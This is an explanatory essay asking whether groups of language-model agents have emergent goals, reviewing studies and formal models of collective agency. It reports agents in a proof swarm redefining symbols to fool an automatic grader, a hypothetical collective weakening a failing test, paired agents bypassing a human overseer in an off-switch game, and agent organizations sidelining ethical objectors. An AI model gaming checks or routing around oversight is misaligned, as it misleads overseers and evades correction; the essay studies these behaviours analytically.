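The rival member-level explanation can include a lot of interaction. An agent may have beliefs about the other agents, react to their messages and want the team to succeed. So showing that agents behave differently together than alone doesn't rule this explanation out. In *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues describe failures that "cannot be reduced to individual agents". This may well be true if it means that testing one agent at a time wouldn't reveal these failures, but the member-level explanation could still be correct.

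Emergent patterns differ from emergent goals. An emergent pattern is a regularity in what a group does that we wouldn't find by studying its members separately, and weak emergence, in Bedau's sense, requires only this. For example, when a crowd leaves a stadium through one gate, a jam forms that nobody intended. If stewards open a second gate, the jam dissolves, and the crowd does nothing to bring it back. A group with an emergent goal would pursue something that neither its members nor its designers aimed at, and would find new ways to reach it when someone got in its way.

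### Information that no single agent carries

Information theory offers one way to test whether a group is more than a collection of individuals. It measures, in bits, how much we learn about one fact from knowing another. One bit settles a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely.

Suppose the date library's two workers each toss a coin to decide whether to write dates with the day or the month first, and a test passes only if they choose the same order. Someone who knows only one worker's choice still gives the test a 50 percent chance of passing, but someone who knows both choices knows the result. Together, the choices give one bit of information about the result that neither gives alone, which is called synergy. If one worker always copied the other and the test passed only when the day came first, either choice alone would give the whole bit, which is called redundancy.

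In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) looked for synergy in groups of ten agents running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Each agent proposed a whole number, and the ten numbers had to add up to a hidden target. The agents couldn't see one another's guesses and didn't know the group's size. After each round they learned only whether the total was too high or too low.

This is hard because agents that all react in the same way will overshoot. Suppose the target is 300 and ten agents each guess 25, for a total of 250. If they all then add 10, the total is 350, and if they all subtract 10 again, it returns to 250. To reach the target, some agents have to change their guesses while others keep theirs.

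Riedl ran 200 groups in each of three conditions. In one, the agents received only the instructions for the game. In another, each also received a persona with an occupation, a personality and values. In the last, they had personas and an instruction to think about what other agents might do. One of his measures was

S = I(Vₜ; Vₜ₊₁) − [I(X₁,ₜ; Vₜ₊₁) + … + I(X₁₀,ₜ; Vₜ₊₁)].

Here Vₜ is the group's error in round t, X₁,ₜ is the first agent's guess relative to an equal share of the target, and I is the information that one quantity carries about the other. If S is positive, the group's error in this round carries more information about its error in the next round than we get by adding up the information each of the ten guesses carries separately.

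About 3.5 percent of the groups showed a significant effect individually, fewer than the 5 percent expected by chance at the threshold Riedl used. But when he combined the results of all the groups, the effect was highly significant, and the median of a corrected score was above zero in all three conditions. The evidence must therefore come from small effects in the same direction across many groups, so it supports few conclusions about any particular group.

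Riedl also tested how well sets of three agents predicted the group's next error. They predicted it reliably only in the groups with the instruction to think about others, and even there, three agents provided hardly any information beyond what the best two of them provided. The groups in the three conditions were about equally successful at the game.

This is evidence from one task of an emergent pattern, but not of an emergent goal, because every agent's instructions gave it the goal of hitting the target. Riedl warns against inferring sophisticated cognition from synergy, which also occurs in very simple systems.

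His measure also isn't designed to find shared goals. Suppose two agents always make the same guess, and that guess fully determines the next error, which is one bit. The group's error carries one bit of information about the next round, but so does each agent's guess, so S is 1 − 2 = −1 even though the pair is perfectly united.

Synergy also isn't a problem for an engineer with full access. An observer who looks at one agent at a time would miss it, but the engineer can read all the logs together. The group's error is the sum of the ten guesses minus the target, so when the target is known, the error can't contain any information about the next round that the ten guesses jointly lack.

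### A preference that only the population has

A better candidate for something the members lack comes from the naming game. Researchers pair agents at random and have each pick a name from a list. They reward both agents if the names match, penalize both if they don't, and then form new pairs. Populations of simple simulated agents settle on a single name this way without anyone coordinating them.

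Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli had language models play this game in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025). Their populations also settled on one name, but some names won far too often for chance to explain. M beat Q, X beat Y and Alice beat Bob in all 40 runs for each pair. F beat J in only 24 of 40 runs, which is weak evidence of a bias, since a fair coin would produce a split at least that uneven about 27 percent of the time.

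In some versions, the agents' own preferences explain the result. When they could choose any letter of the alphabet, they favored A from the start, and the population settled on A. The surprising claim is that a population can be biased even when its members show no preference in tests before playing any rounds.

Here is one way that could happen. Suppose an agent with no history picks Q or M with equal probability. After a match, it repeats its choice. After a mismatch, an agent that picked Q switches 60 percent of the time, but an agent that picked M switches only 40 percent of the time. In the first round, half the pairs mismatch on average, and in the second round the agents from those pairs pick M 60 percent of the time. The others are still evenly split, so M's overall share rises to

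0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.55.

If only the latest round matters, the share is about 60 percent one round later, and it keeps rising. Testing a fresh agent would never reveal this, but testing one that has just had a mismatch would. In this example, the population's bias follows from how its members behave in the situations the game puts them in.

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, raised a different objection. Language models are trained on text about coordination games, so the agents may have recognized the naming game and reproduced its well-known outcome. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) answered that the collective bias arises from interactions in the population, and that such effects differ from model to model.

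The objection is strongest against the finding that the agents converge at all. Knowing how the game usually ends gives an agent no obvious reason to prefer M to Q, though its training data could also have given it a preference for certain letters. The dispute is about where the agents' dispositions come from, and whichever side is right, the population has a bias, not a goal. The study also found that a large enough minority of agents committed to another name could make everyone else adopt it. If the population had been trying to keep its convention, we would expect it to resist.

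### Organizations that behave worse than the model they run on

The names in a game don't matter to anyone, but the group's behavior looked much more like the pursuit of a goal in a study from Anthropic and its collaborators. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave the same 12 tasks to single agents and to organizations of agents running on the same model.

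In ten of the tasks, a simulated consultancy wrote a proposal for a client. Its managers, specialists and interns communicated by email. The researchers based the scenarios on cases in which US federal agencies had taken action against companies. One client was a regional bank that wanted more customers and higher margins, which Countrywide Financial had achieved through discriminatory lending. The single agent got a list of the same roles and had to simulate the consultants' deliberations before writing, so that role-playing alone couldn't explain a difference between it and the group.

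With Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, the organizations' work scored higher than the single agents' work for business value and lower for ethics. In the consultancy, ethics meant following the principles Anthropic had published for its models. The single agents scored 2.92 points higher on ethics, on a scale from 1 to 7. They refused more often, and a refusal counted as perfectly ethical, but a gap of 2.27 points remained when the researchers removed the refusals. People who rated 74 of the proposals without knowing their source also found the organizations' proposals less ethical, by 0.38 to 0.72 on a scale from 0 to 1.

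In the other two tasks, a software team had to build either a news recommender or a system for deciding which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. False news attracted more views, so a recommender that optimized for views would promote misinformation. Single agents mostly added fixed rules to filter out suspicious articles, but the teams mostly didn't.

An observer who supposed that the organization wanted profit and cared little about ethics would have predicted all this better than someone who had only tested Opus 4.1 on its own. But the transcripts also contain an explanation in terms of the individual members. Managers divided the work into small tasks, and an agent preparing financial projections or searching the web didn't consider the ethics of the whole proposal. In one software run, an agent asked a colleague to approve a strategy that maximized misinformation. The colleague had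 written a more balanced algorithm, but approved the request without mentioning the conflict.

The isolation of objectors is the nearest thing to an emergent goal in the study. When an agent raised ethical concerns, agents busy with their own tasks ignored its emails and then stopped writing to it, and the proposal went ahead. The organization got around an obstacle, as a group with a goal should. But this could happen without any agent pursuing the organization's goal. It was enough for each agent to want useful replies for its own task and to stop writing to colleagues who didn't send any.

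The researchers also changed the model. The table gives the single agents' lead on ethics, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Setting | Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 0.483 | 0.045 |
| News recommender | 0.142 | 0.142 |
| Sepsis treatment | 0.154 | 0.007 |

A goal that belonged to the organization should survive a change of members. But in two of the three settings, the gap nearly vanished with the newer model. Shen and colleagues also found no consistent gap with two of OpenAI's models, although one of those was bad at following the consultancy's email format. By contrast, the gap with the original model changed little across 90 consultancies that differed in size, roles and lines of communication. The members' dispositions apparently mattered more than how the researchers organized them.

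So the study shows an emergent pattern, which matters to anybody who tests a model alone and then deploys fifty copies. But it doesn't show an emergent goal, because the organizations effectively pursued a business goal that came from the client's request.

### Two agents that accept correction alone but not together

A corrigible agent lets people correct it or switch it off. In *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026) prove that two agents that are each corrigible alone can fail to be corrigible as a pair.

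The analysis starts from a one-agent model that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2017. The agent can act, switch itself off, or wait for a human to decide. The human knows how good the action would be but sometimes makes the wrong choice. Waiting can prevent the agent from doing harm by mistake, but it also lets the human block a useful action. The agent is corrigible if it expects waiting to turn out at least as well as acting or switching itself off.

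Suppose the agent's estimate of the action's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and β measures how error-prone the human is. Then the agent is corrigible exactly when

|μ| ≤ σ² / 2β.

An agent that is unsure will wait. An agent that is confident, or that has an unreliable overseer, won't.

In Agrawal and colleagues' example, two agents each control an advertising campaign, and a marketing manager oversees both. Each agent expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other's −0.48, with σ and β both equal to 1. Because 0.48 is less than 0.5, each agent would wait if the other campaign were not an option. If both campaigns run, they share a budget, and together they are worth 40 percent of the first campaign's value plus 60 percent of the second's. The table shows what each agent expects, with agent 1's figure first.

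| | Agent 2 launches | Agent 2 waits | Agent 2 scraps its campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 launches | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| Agent 1 waits | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| Agent 1 scraps its campaign | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

If both agents wait, agent 1 can do slightly better by launching (0.41 instead of 0.39), because the manager can then no longer choose only the other campaign. If agent 1 launches, agent 2 does better by launching too (0.10 instead of 0.03). If agent 2 launches, agent 1 also does better by launching (−0.10 instead of −0.18). Both launching is the only outcome where neither agent would do better by changing its choice alone, so both bypass the manager.

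The pair behaves less like a rational agent than either of its members does, although the phrase "collectively incorrigible" can give the impression that the pair resists correction. Both agents expect more from waiting together (0.39 and 0.40) than from launching together (−0.10 and 0.10), so treating the pair as a single rational agent leads to the wrong prediction that they will wait. Working out what each agent believes and wants gives the right prediction, even though the pattern is emergent.

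The result depends on how the values of the actions combine. If the campaigns' values add up, each agent's choice is independent of the other's, because the other campaign contributes the same amount whatever the first agent does. Agrawal and colleagues prove that individually corrigible agents are then corrigible together. A small departure from additivity can undo this guarantee. If running both campaigns brings a bonus of 0.15, an agent that expects 0.4 from its own will act as though it expected 0.55, above the threshold of 0.5. Agrawal and colleagues focus on two agents that choose at the same moment and can't talk to each other, and they don't establish how often such failures occur.

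An earlier version of the paper contains a game in which assuming a group-level goal might help predict what the members do. Two countries' AI systems detect a threat to undersea cables. In Agrawal and colleagues' figures, each system gets 6 if both wait for human approval and 3 if both act. If only one acts, it gets 4 and the other gets 2. A system that expects the other to wait should wait, and one that expects the other to act should act. The members' goals alone therefore don't determine whether both wait or both act. An observer who assumed that the systems were jointly seeking the best result for both would predict that they wait. If real agents usually did wait, this assumption would predict their behavior better than the members' goals alone. However, the members' expectations about each other would explain the same choice, and an engineer with full access could look for those expectations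 in the logs.

### A swarm that split

In September 2026, Google DeepMind researchers published a study of a group of AI agents large and free enough to have developed a goal of its own. According to tbreak, Davide Paglieri and five colleagues ran 100 agents on Gemini 3.1 Pro, with the same weights and core prompts but different personas. The agents had to prove 71 mathematical conjectures in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. They could message one another, post on a public board and read a shared library, where the system put every proof that the automatic grader accepted. Their prompt forbade cheating.

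The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* reports that the swarm solved 37 of the problems honestly in the first 57 minutes. Then an agent called prover-theta discovered that it could redefine the symbols in a conjecture to make the statement trivially true without the grader detecting it. Other agents found its fake proofs in the library and copied the trick. Within 27 minutes, the swarm had "solved" the remaining 34 problems.

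The agents didn't act as one. Nine percent cheated without hesitation, and another 5 percent held back at first and then cheated. Twenty-four percent refused and protested by warning their peers, filing complaints and, in some cases, stopping work. The other 62 percent never noticed. According to a passage from the paper that skybrian quotes in *A case study on emergent cheating and whistleblowing in autonomous research swarms*, a post on the forum Tildes, these agents were still working on real proofs when the problems ran out, and many ended up repeatedly checking for new ones.

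No single goal fits the swarm's behavior well. "The swarm wants genuine proofs" fits only the first 57 minutes. "The swarm wants accepted files" correctly predicts that the problems will run out, but it is wrong about the 86 agents that didn't cheat. Fourteen agents were enough to produce the result, so it is weak evidence of what the whole swarm wanted.

The members' goals and the design explain much more. Each problem went permanently to whoever submitted first, so honest agents saw the supply shrink while they worked. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, reports that some agents began cheating because they had watched cheats succeed and concluded that the prompt's threat was a bluff, and others because cheaters kept beating them to the answer. The protesters failed because they couldn't remove fake proofs or punish anyone, and nobody was reading the complaints during the run. Even with this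 explanation, the engineer couldn't easily have predicted which agents would cheat, since they all had the same weights and core prompts.

Disagreement doesn't rule out a group goal. A company can pursue profit while a quarter of its employees object to how it does so. The paper also reports that the swarm split the same way in independent runs, so it did have a stable emergent pattern. But a company has procedures for deciding what to do despite objections, and its employees mostly go along with the decision. The swarm had a message board and a library but no way to settle disagreements. By contrast, the DeepMind researchers saw little dissent among the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026.

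Explicitly giving a group a goal doesn't guarantee that the group will pursue it, either. In one of the Minecraft tests that Tom's Hardware reported, researchers told 50 agents to build a thriving civilization, but this goal was a poor guide to what the agents did. The trial doesn't show that a goal emerged from the group or that the agents shared the one they were assigned. Likewise, the variable `goal` in the engineer's controller shows only what she asked for.

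## How can the two kinds of explanation be tested against each other?

The engineer's collective may pursue something other than what she asked for, so she needs a way to score any claim about its goal. She can compare an explanation based on that goal with a mechanical one by checking how much probability each assigned to what the collective did next.

### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, made this comparison with Bayes' rule. The rule multiplies the starting odds between two hypotheses by the ratio of the evidence's probability under one to its probability under the other. One hypothesis was that a system is a device, which reacts to its inputs according to a table of reactions. The other was that it is an agent, which takes the best actions for some goal apart from occasional mistakes. Each hypothesis started with a probability of 50 percent.

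They tried this on a triangle moving through a small grid with walls and four colored balloons. A device's next move could depend only on its last move and on what was in front of it, which still allows more than 100 trillion possible devices. An agent's goal was to reach one particular balloon of the four. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, the agent hypothesis was more than 900 times as probable as the device hypothesis. Because the blue balloon was hard to reach, the agent hypothesis was also more probable when the triangle took 66 steps to get there instead of the necessary 36. The device hypothesis was more probable when the triangle ran in circles or simply turned at each wall. It also had a probability of 92 percent when the triangle moved at random, though neither hypothesis explained those moves well.

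Orseau and colleagues say in a footnote that they ignore the design stance. In their setup, an observer has to infer a device's table from its behavior. The date library's engineer has the actual program, so their result for a given system may not hold for her.

### Ten choices

Suppose the date library fails ten tests, one after another. Each time, the agents can either repair the library or weaken the test until it passes. The first nine times, they repair the library. The tenth time, after trying and failing several times to repair it, they weaken the test.

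An observer who thinks the collective wants a correct library gives each repair a probability of 90 percent, which leaves 10 percent for the weakened test. A rival observer assumes that the agents choose as if by tossing a coin, so he gives each option 50 percent. The engineer saved the collective's state before each choice and restarted it from there 200 times. For every choice, including the last, about 95 percent of the restarts led to the same choice the agents had made.

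| Forecast | Each of the nine repairs | The weakened test | All ten choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.001 |
| It wants a correct library | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9⁹ × 0.1 ≈ 0.039 |
| Simulation from the code | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60 |

The results are about 40 times as probable under the goal explanation as under the coin explanation. If the observer initially thought the goal a quarter as likely as the coin, he should now favor the goal by about 10 to 1. But the results are about 15 times as probable under the simulation as under the goal, mostly because the result of the weakened test was 9.5 times as probable under the simulation.

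The observer should also name the goal in advance. Ten coin tosses have an 11 in 1,024 chance, or about 1 percent, of matching any given goal at least nine times. If he tries a hundred unrelated goals after the fact, he can expect about one to fit this well by luck. Orseau and colleagues guard against this by dividing the agent hypothesis's initial probability among all the goals considered, so a longer list leaves less for each.

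Attributing a goal to the system might have predicted its choices as well as the simulation did. "It wants approval and takes the easiest route" fits all ten choices, and an observer who had used it to assign each a 95 percent probability would also score 0.60. The engineer's access therefore doesn't guarantee that her simulation will predict better than every goal an observer might propose, but it does mean that a proposed goal has to be tested against her simulation as well as a coin toss.

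### Does the length of the code count against it?

When two explanations predict equally well, people usually prefer the shorter one. Orseau and colleagues discuss a precise version of this preference, in which an explanation's initial probability halves with every extra bit in its description. They use the network that proposed moves in AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, as an example of a system that suits the intentional stance. A mechanical description of the network is a huge list of seemingly arbitrary weights, while the intentional description, "it wants to win", is very short.

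This penalty is very large for an outsider who has to guess the program. Even a 1,000-byte program takes 8,000 bits. The simulation's 15-to-1 lead over ten choices is worth only about 4 bits. At that rate, it would need about 20,000 choices to make up for the program's length if describing the goal took no bits.

Long programs are penalized because an observer is unlikely to pick the right one from all the possible programs, but the engineer already has it. Orseau and colleagues allow initial probabilities to depend on the observer's background knowledge and computing limits. Given what the engineer knows, the program starts with a probability close to 1 however long it is, and a goal has to be worth adding to it. An engineer with full access therefore has no reason to favor an explanation based on goals just because it is shorter.

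Predicting from the goal still takes much less work. The engineer needed 200 restarts for each of ten choices, or 2,000 partial runs, while the observer needed a moment's thought. A "speed prior" can account for this difference by giving lower initial probabilities to explanations that take longer to compute. Orseau and colleagues noticed that if this penalty applies only to device explanations, almost everything may look like an agent, because the computation needed to find the best actions for a goal goes unpenalized. They suggested compensating by doubling the penalty for the length of a goal, but that correction is rough, and a different one could change which explanation is favored. In practice, how much accuracy the engineer should give up to save time depends on how serious the consequences of a wrong prediction would be for her.

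A goal may also keep the advantage of carrying over to changed systems. Suppose the engineer switches to a new language model, and the collective makes ten more choices. The observer's goal again fits nine of them, for a score of 0.039. If the engineer reuses her old 95 percent forecasts and they are right only seven times, her score is 0.95⁷ × 0.05³, or about 0.00009, so the goal's score is more than 400 times hers. She can regain the higher score by rerunning the simulation with the new model, so the goal's advantage lasts only until then.

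### When can one agent stand in for several?

These scores depend on which choices the collective happened to face. A more demanding test is whether treating a group as one agent still gives correct predictions when somebody changes the system. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) formalizes this test, starting from causal games.

A causal game is a diagram of who decides what and what follows from it. Its points stand for decisions, chance events or how well a player does, and its arrows show what influences what. In the version Jørgensen and colleagues use, every point also has a mechanism, the rule that determines its value. A decision's mechanism is the decision-maker's policy. They call the decision-maker an agent if there is a fixed utility function, a numerical measure of how good each outcome is, for which its policy is a best response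 however the other mechanisms are set.

They then compare a detailed game with a simpler one using causal abstraction. A translation matches parts of the detailed game with parts of the simple one and matches changes in the same way. The simple game is a valid abstraction if we get the same probabilities by two routes:

- We make a change in the detailed game, see what happens, and translate the result.
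- We translate the change, make it in the simple game, and see what happens there.

If the simple game replaces several agents with one, and both routes agree, then those agents can count as one collective agent. Jørgensen and colleagues call an abstraction strong if every possible change to the simple game corresponds to some change to the detailed one.

Their main example is an actor-critic system, a common design in reinforcement learning, where programs learn from rewards. The actor chooses an action. The critic predicts the reward for each action, and its utility depends only on the accuracy of its predictions. The actor's utility is the critic's prediction. So the actor's goal is a high prediction, the critic's goal is an accurate one, and neither has the actual reward as its goal.

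Suppose there are two actions and two states of the world. Action 0 leads to state 1 with a probability of 20 percent and action 1 does so with a probability of 80 percent. A reward follows 10 percent of the time in state 0 and 90 percent of the time in state 1. An accurate critic will predict

action 0: 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.26

action 1: 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.74,

and the actor will choose action 1. Now suppose someone swaps the rewards of the two states. The critic's predictions swap too, and the actor switches to action 0. Whatever rewards and probabilities we put in, the pair chooses the action with the highest expected reward. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that a game with one agent that maximizes reward is a strong abstraction of the game with two. This also settles a puzzle from earlier work, in which a standard test found that neither the actor nor the critic had an incentive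 to influence the state, although the system as a whole clearly seemed to have one.

The pair therefore has a goal that neither member has. People build actor-critic systems to maximize reward, so this goal isn't emergent. The group-level goal is correct and gives a shorter explanation, but someone with full access could do without it, because the two lines of arithmetic above use only the critic's and the actor's own utilities.

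The one-agent game also has no counterpart for the critic, so an engineer can't use it to predict what happens if someone tampers with the critic's figures. If a fault makes the critic output 0.9 for the worse action, the actor will choose that action. To predict this, the engineer has to know that the actor relies on a critic.

### Goals that fit anything

Any system can be given a goal if the goal can be empty. Suppose we say that a stone is equally satisfied with every outcome. Everything it does is then a best response, because nothing else would have been better. Jørgensen and colleagues point out that a constant utility function like this fits every variable in a causal game. It never leads to a false prediction because it doesn't rule out any behavior.

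They therefore call an agent non-trivial only if its policy differs between at least two settings of the other mechanisms. This is a low bar, but it does exclude some groups. Their Proposition 16 states that a group can't be a non-trivial agent in a strong abstraction if two conditions hold:

- The translation doesn't merge different situations that the group's decision depends on.
- The policy of each part of the decision stays the same however the rest of the system changes.

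This is because a group can't adjust its policy if its parts never adjust theirs. The condition about merging is needed because, if the translation put two situations under one label, the group might seem to change its policy when only the mix of situations had changed.

The three agents that vote on a change to the date library appear to meet both conditions. Each votes the same way whether the storage software will accept the change or refuse it, and the majority rule is fixed. If they do meet both conditions, the proposition confirms that "the group wants the change" adds nothing to the votes and the rule.

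The planner, workers and reviewer are harder to classify. The model's weights don't change during a run, so in one sense each agent has a fixed policy that always turns the same text into the same range of replies. But a worker that reads "this folder is now read-only" and saves its file elsewhere has, in an ordinary sense, changed its policy. Whether the proposition applies depends on whether we treat the message as an input to a fixed policy or as part of what changed it.

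Sharing a goal doesn't necessarily make two agents into one, either. In another example from Jørgensen and colleagues, two agents each choose 0 or 1. Both get 1 point if they both choose 0, 2 points if they both choose 1, and nothing if they differ. A single agent making both choices would always take the 2 points. But two agents can get stuck choosing 0, just as the two systems protecting undersea cables could both act when both would have done better to wait. Jørgensen and colleagues show that the pair counts as one agent if each assumes the other will adapt to its choice.

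*Avalon-M1* (2026) describes training organizations of language-model agents with a shared reward for their collective result. The two-agent example shows that the shared reward alone isn't enough to conclude that such an organization wants the reward. Whether it does also depends on how the agents respond to one another.

### Countries as agents

Real groups rarely match a single agent exactly, so Jørgensen and colleagues also measured how closely some simulated ones do. They created five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, and each country voted on how much to pollute. A citizen's utility was

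a·q − b·q² − d·Q²,

where q is the pollution of the citizen's own country, Q is the total for all five, and a, b and d vary from citizen to citizen. Pollution at home is profitable up to a point, and total pollution is harmful to everyone. The researchers then changed the citizens' preferences, as a tax or a campaign might, by lowering the value of a by different amounts for different people.

In the detailed model, all 1,000 citizens are players, and the outcome is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player would gain by changing only their own. In the simple model, the only players are the five countries. Each country has one utility function of the same form as a citizen's, and the five reach an equilibrium among themselves. The researchers trained a neural network on 1,000 simulated examples to translate changes in citizens' preferences into changes in the countries' preferences.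 They tested the result on 500 new examples and compared it with a forecast that pollution would always stay at the levels from before any preferences changed.

They tried three ways of voting. Under the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism, citizens report their preferences, payments give them a reason to be honest, and the country picks the level with the highest total utility. Under median voting, the country adopts the median vote. Under random dictator, the country follows the preference of one citizen chosen at random.

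| Voting method | Average error, countries as agents | Average error, constant forecast | Change in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves | 0.062 | 1.254 | −95.0% |
| Median voting | 0.142 | 1.248 | −88.6% |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 | +9.3% |

The good result for Vickrey-Clarke-Groves follows from the setup. The citizens' utilities add up to an expression of the same form, with the sums of a, b and d as its coefficients. Each country therefore maximizes the kind of utility that the simple model assigns to it, and the remaining error comes from estimating the translation. The result for median voting is more informative, because the setup didn't guarantee that a median would behave like a single agent with this kind of utility.

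A group can fail the test even though every one of its decisions serves a goal. Under random dictator, a lottery picks a citizen for each decision, and the country does what that citizen wants. Anyone who knows which citizens won can calculate the outcome from their preferences, so in this case a log of the winners is more useful for predicting decisions than a theory of what the country wants.

These figures don't show that goals predict better than the design. The constant forecast is a weak comparison because it ignores the changes in preferences. The detailed model produced the test's correct answers, so someone who could run it would have made no errors, and goals could not have improved their predictions. Jørgensen and colleagues also didn't test a network that predicted pollution directly from the citizens' preferences without treating countries as agents. Such a network might have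 done equally well, since it could have used the same preferences and learned from the same examples as theirs.

### Which reasons survive full access?

Jørgensen and colleagues give three possible reasons for using a simple model with collective agents:

- The detailed system may be a black box in which we can't try out new changes.
- Calculating what the detailed system will do may take too much computing power.
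- We may want to answer abstract questions such as how country A would react if country B adopted some policy.

Full access mostly removes the first reason, since the engineer can test changes on a saved copy of the date library. She still can't test changes that involve a model she has no permission to call or that would do damage outside her system.

Describing an AI collective by its supposed goal can still save computing power. The voting experiment runs in minutes on a laptop, but a large collective doesn't, so a simpler model would be useful. However, somebody first has to learn the translation between the collective and its supposed goal, which took 1,000 examples from the detailed model in the voting experiment. If each example were a full run of a large collective, learning the translation could use more computing power than the simpler model saved. An observer who guesses the goal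 from a prompt avoids that computation but has no evidence that the abstraction is accurate.

The last reason also holds. "How would the collective react if its budget were halved?" doesn't specify which agents would lose their share, so the engineer has no single simulation to run. She could simulate a few ways of making the cut, and if the results were all alike, she would have her answer. A valid one-agent model would give the answer directly, but nobody has shown that such a model exists for the date library. Jørgensen and colleagues did not test any language-model collective. They discuss language-model agents only as a future application, for example to check whether two AI debaters meant to oppose each other have begun to collude.

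### Does the answer depend on the observer?

Even with a formal test, somebody has to decide what to count as the system. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that we can say whether something is an agent only relative to a reference frame, a set of prior choices about how to look at it. They start from the premise that an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behavior to pursue it. They argue that each of these four conditions requires a choice that the system itself doesn't settle.

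For the date library, much depends on where an observer draws the boundary. If it includes only the four language models, the loop that calls them again after a rejection is part of their surroundings, and the models only answer when called. If it also includes the loop, the collective itself keeps trying until the reviewer approves.

Abel and colleagues apply a version of the constant-utility problem to goals. A reward of zero for everything is consistent with any behavior, and we can describe a broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20 degrees as having the goal of doing exactly that. To exclude such cases, we need a further principle, such as a preference for simple or useful goals. Adaptation has a similar problem, because we can describe a fixed rule that gives different outputs for different inputs either as adapting or as never changing. The same difficulty came up with the worker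 and the read-only folder.

Abel and colleagues argue philosophically and give neither a formal proof nor a mathematical definition of a reference frame. They also call the choice of frame arbitrary, which is a stronger claim than their examples support. Someone who wants to predict whether the date library will recover from a rejection has a good reason to put the loop inside the boundary. Abel and colleagues similarly propose that one could choose frames for their predictive or explanatory power.

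*Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) proposes checking mathematically whether a system's dynamics are consistent with its being a rational agent with beliefs and goals, without comparing how well different stances predict it. (A POMDP is a decision problem in which the agent can't observe everything relevant.) But according to *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024), the conditions for a consistent interpretation in terms of beliefs are fairly weak. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) adds that there are generally many ways to interpret a system as an agent, and questions whether we can distinguish agents from non-agents in principle.

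Consistency is therefore too easy a test for the redundancy argument. If nearly every collective is consistent with some goal, the engineer learns very little by finding one for the date library. Comparing predictions avoids this problem because, once she has fixed the boundary and the choices to predict, the scores no longer depend on the observer. The available rival forecasts and the resources they require still do.

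### Predicting language-model groups without goals

Several studies from 2026 predict what groups of language-model agents will do, and none of them ascribes a goal to the group. In *Physics of Agents*, El, Paeng and colleagues (2026) ran about 10,000 groups, most with 32 agents. The agents exchanged messages about a mathematics problem or a political statement for eight rounds and could change their minds after each round. The researchers adapted a model that physicists use for magnets, in which each atom tends to line up with its neighbors. In their version, an agent's next opinion depends on its own leanings, pressure from the agents it hears from, and some randomness.

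Given only the initial opinions, the model predicted how groups' opinions would develop on new questions better than all the standard methods the researchers compared it with. It also worked on a type of communication network it hadn't been fitted to. On mathematics problems, majorities that started out wrong switched to the correct answer more often than the reverse, so one might say these groups were seeking the truth. In the fitted model, this happens because agents with the correct answer influenced others more strongly. On political statements, groups often drifted toward the political right, which we wouldn't expect from a general desire for truth.

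In *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, Baumann and Starnini (2026) measured single agents. They asked a small open model thousands of times whether it would share a political post that a given number of the accounts it followed had shared. They used the answers to calculate how far the post would spread through networks of 1,000 agents. When they then ran the full networks, the predictions were mostly accurate, including how many agents had to start sharing a post before it spread widely.

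The method failed when the researchers left out part of each agent's situation. An agent almost never shared a post when 2 of its 10 contacts had, but when 20 of 100 had, it did so 20 to 94 percent of the time, depending on the post. A forecast that used only the fraction of contacts could not distinguish these cases and mispredicted how posts spread. With the right measurements, the researchers could predict the spread in any new network without querying the model again. Similarly, *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding* (2026) reports that two quantities measured on a single agent largely determine whether a debating group reaches the truth.

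So goals aren't the only explanations that can carry over to changed systems. Baumann and Starnini's measurements carry over to any arrangement of the same agents. A different language model would need new measurements, while a group-level goal might still apply. Their agents were also very simple. Each saw one post and two numbers, remembered nothing and answered yes or no, so complete measurements were unsurprisingly enough, as Baumann and Starnini acknowledge. A worker in the date library may read thousands of lines before it acts, and nobody could measure its response to every possible text.

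Predicting the members well doesn't guarantee a good prediction of the group. Suppose 60 of 100 agents end up agreeing with a statement. One forecast gets 90 agents right, but its ten mistakes are all agents who agreed, so it predicts 50. Another gets only 85 right, but it wrongly counts eight agents as disagreeing and seven as agreeing, so its mistakes almost cancel out and it predicts 59. Itkin (2026) found a milder version of this in *Local Predictability and Collective Fidelity in LLM-Agent Societies*, a reanalysis of 9,455 of El and colleagues' groups. Information about neighbors improved predictions of individual agents in all 16 settings he examined, but how much it helped predict the group depended on how the test groups differed from those he used for fitting. Mistakes can also build up when a forecast starts each round from its own earlier predictions.

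This warning applies to predicting a collective from its members' goals as well as to using statistical models. An engineer who is usually right about what the planner and the workers will do next may still be wrong about where the run will end. Forecasts based on a group-level goal may have their best chance of beating other forecasts in long runs, where small errors about the members accumulate. None of these studies included such a forecast, so we don't know whether it would do better.

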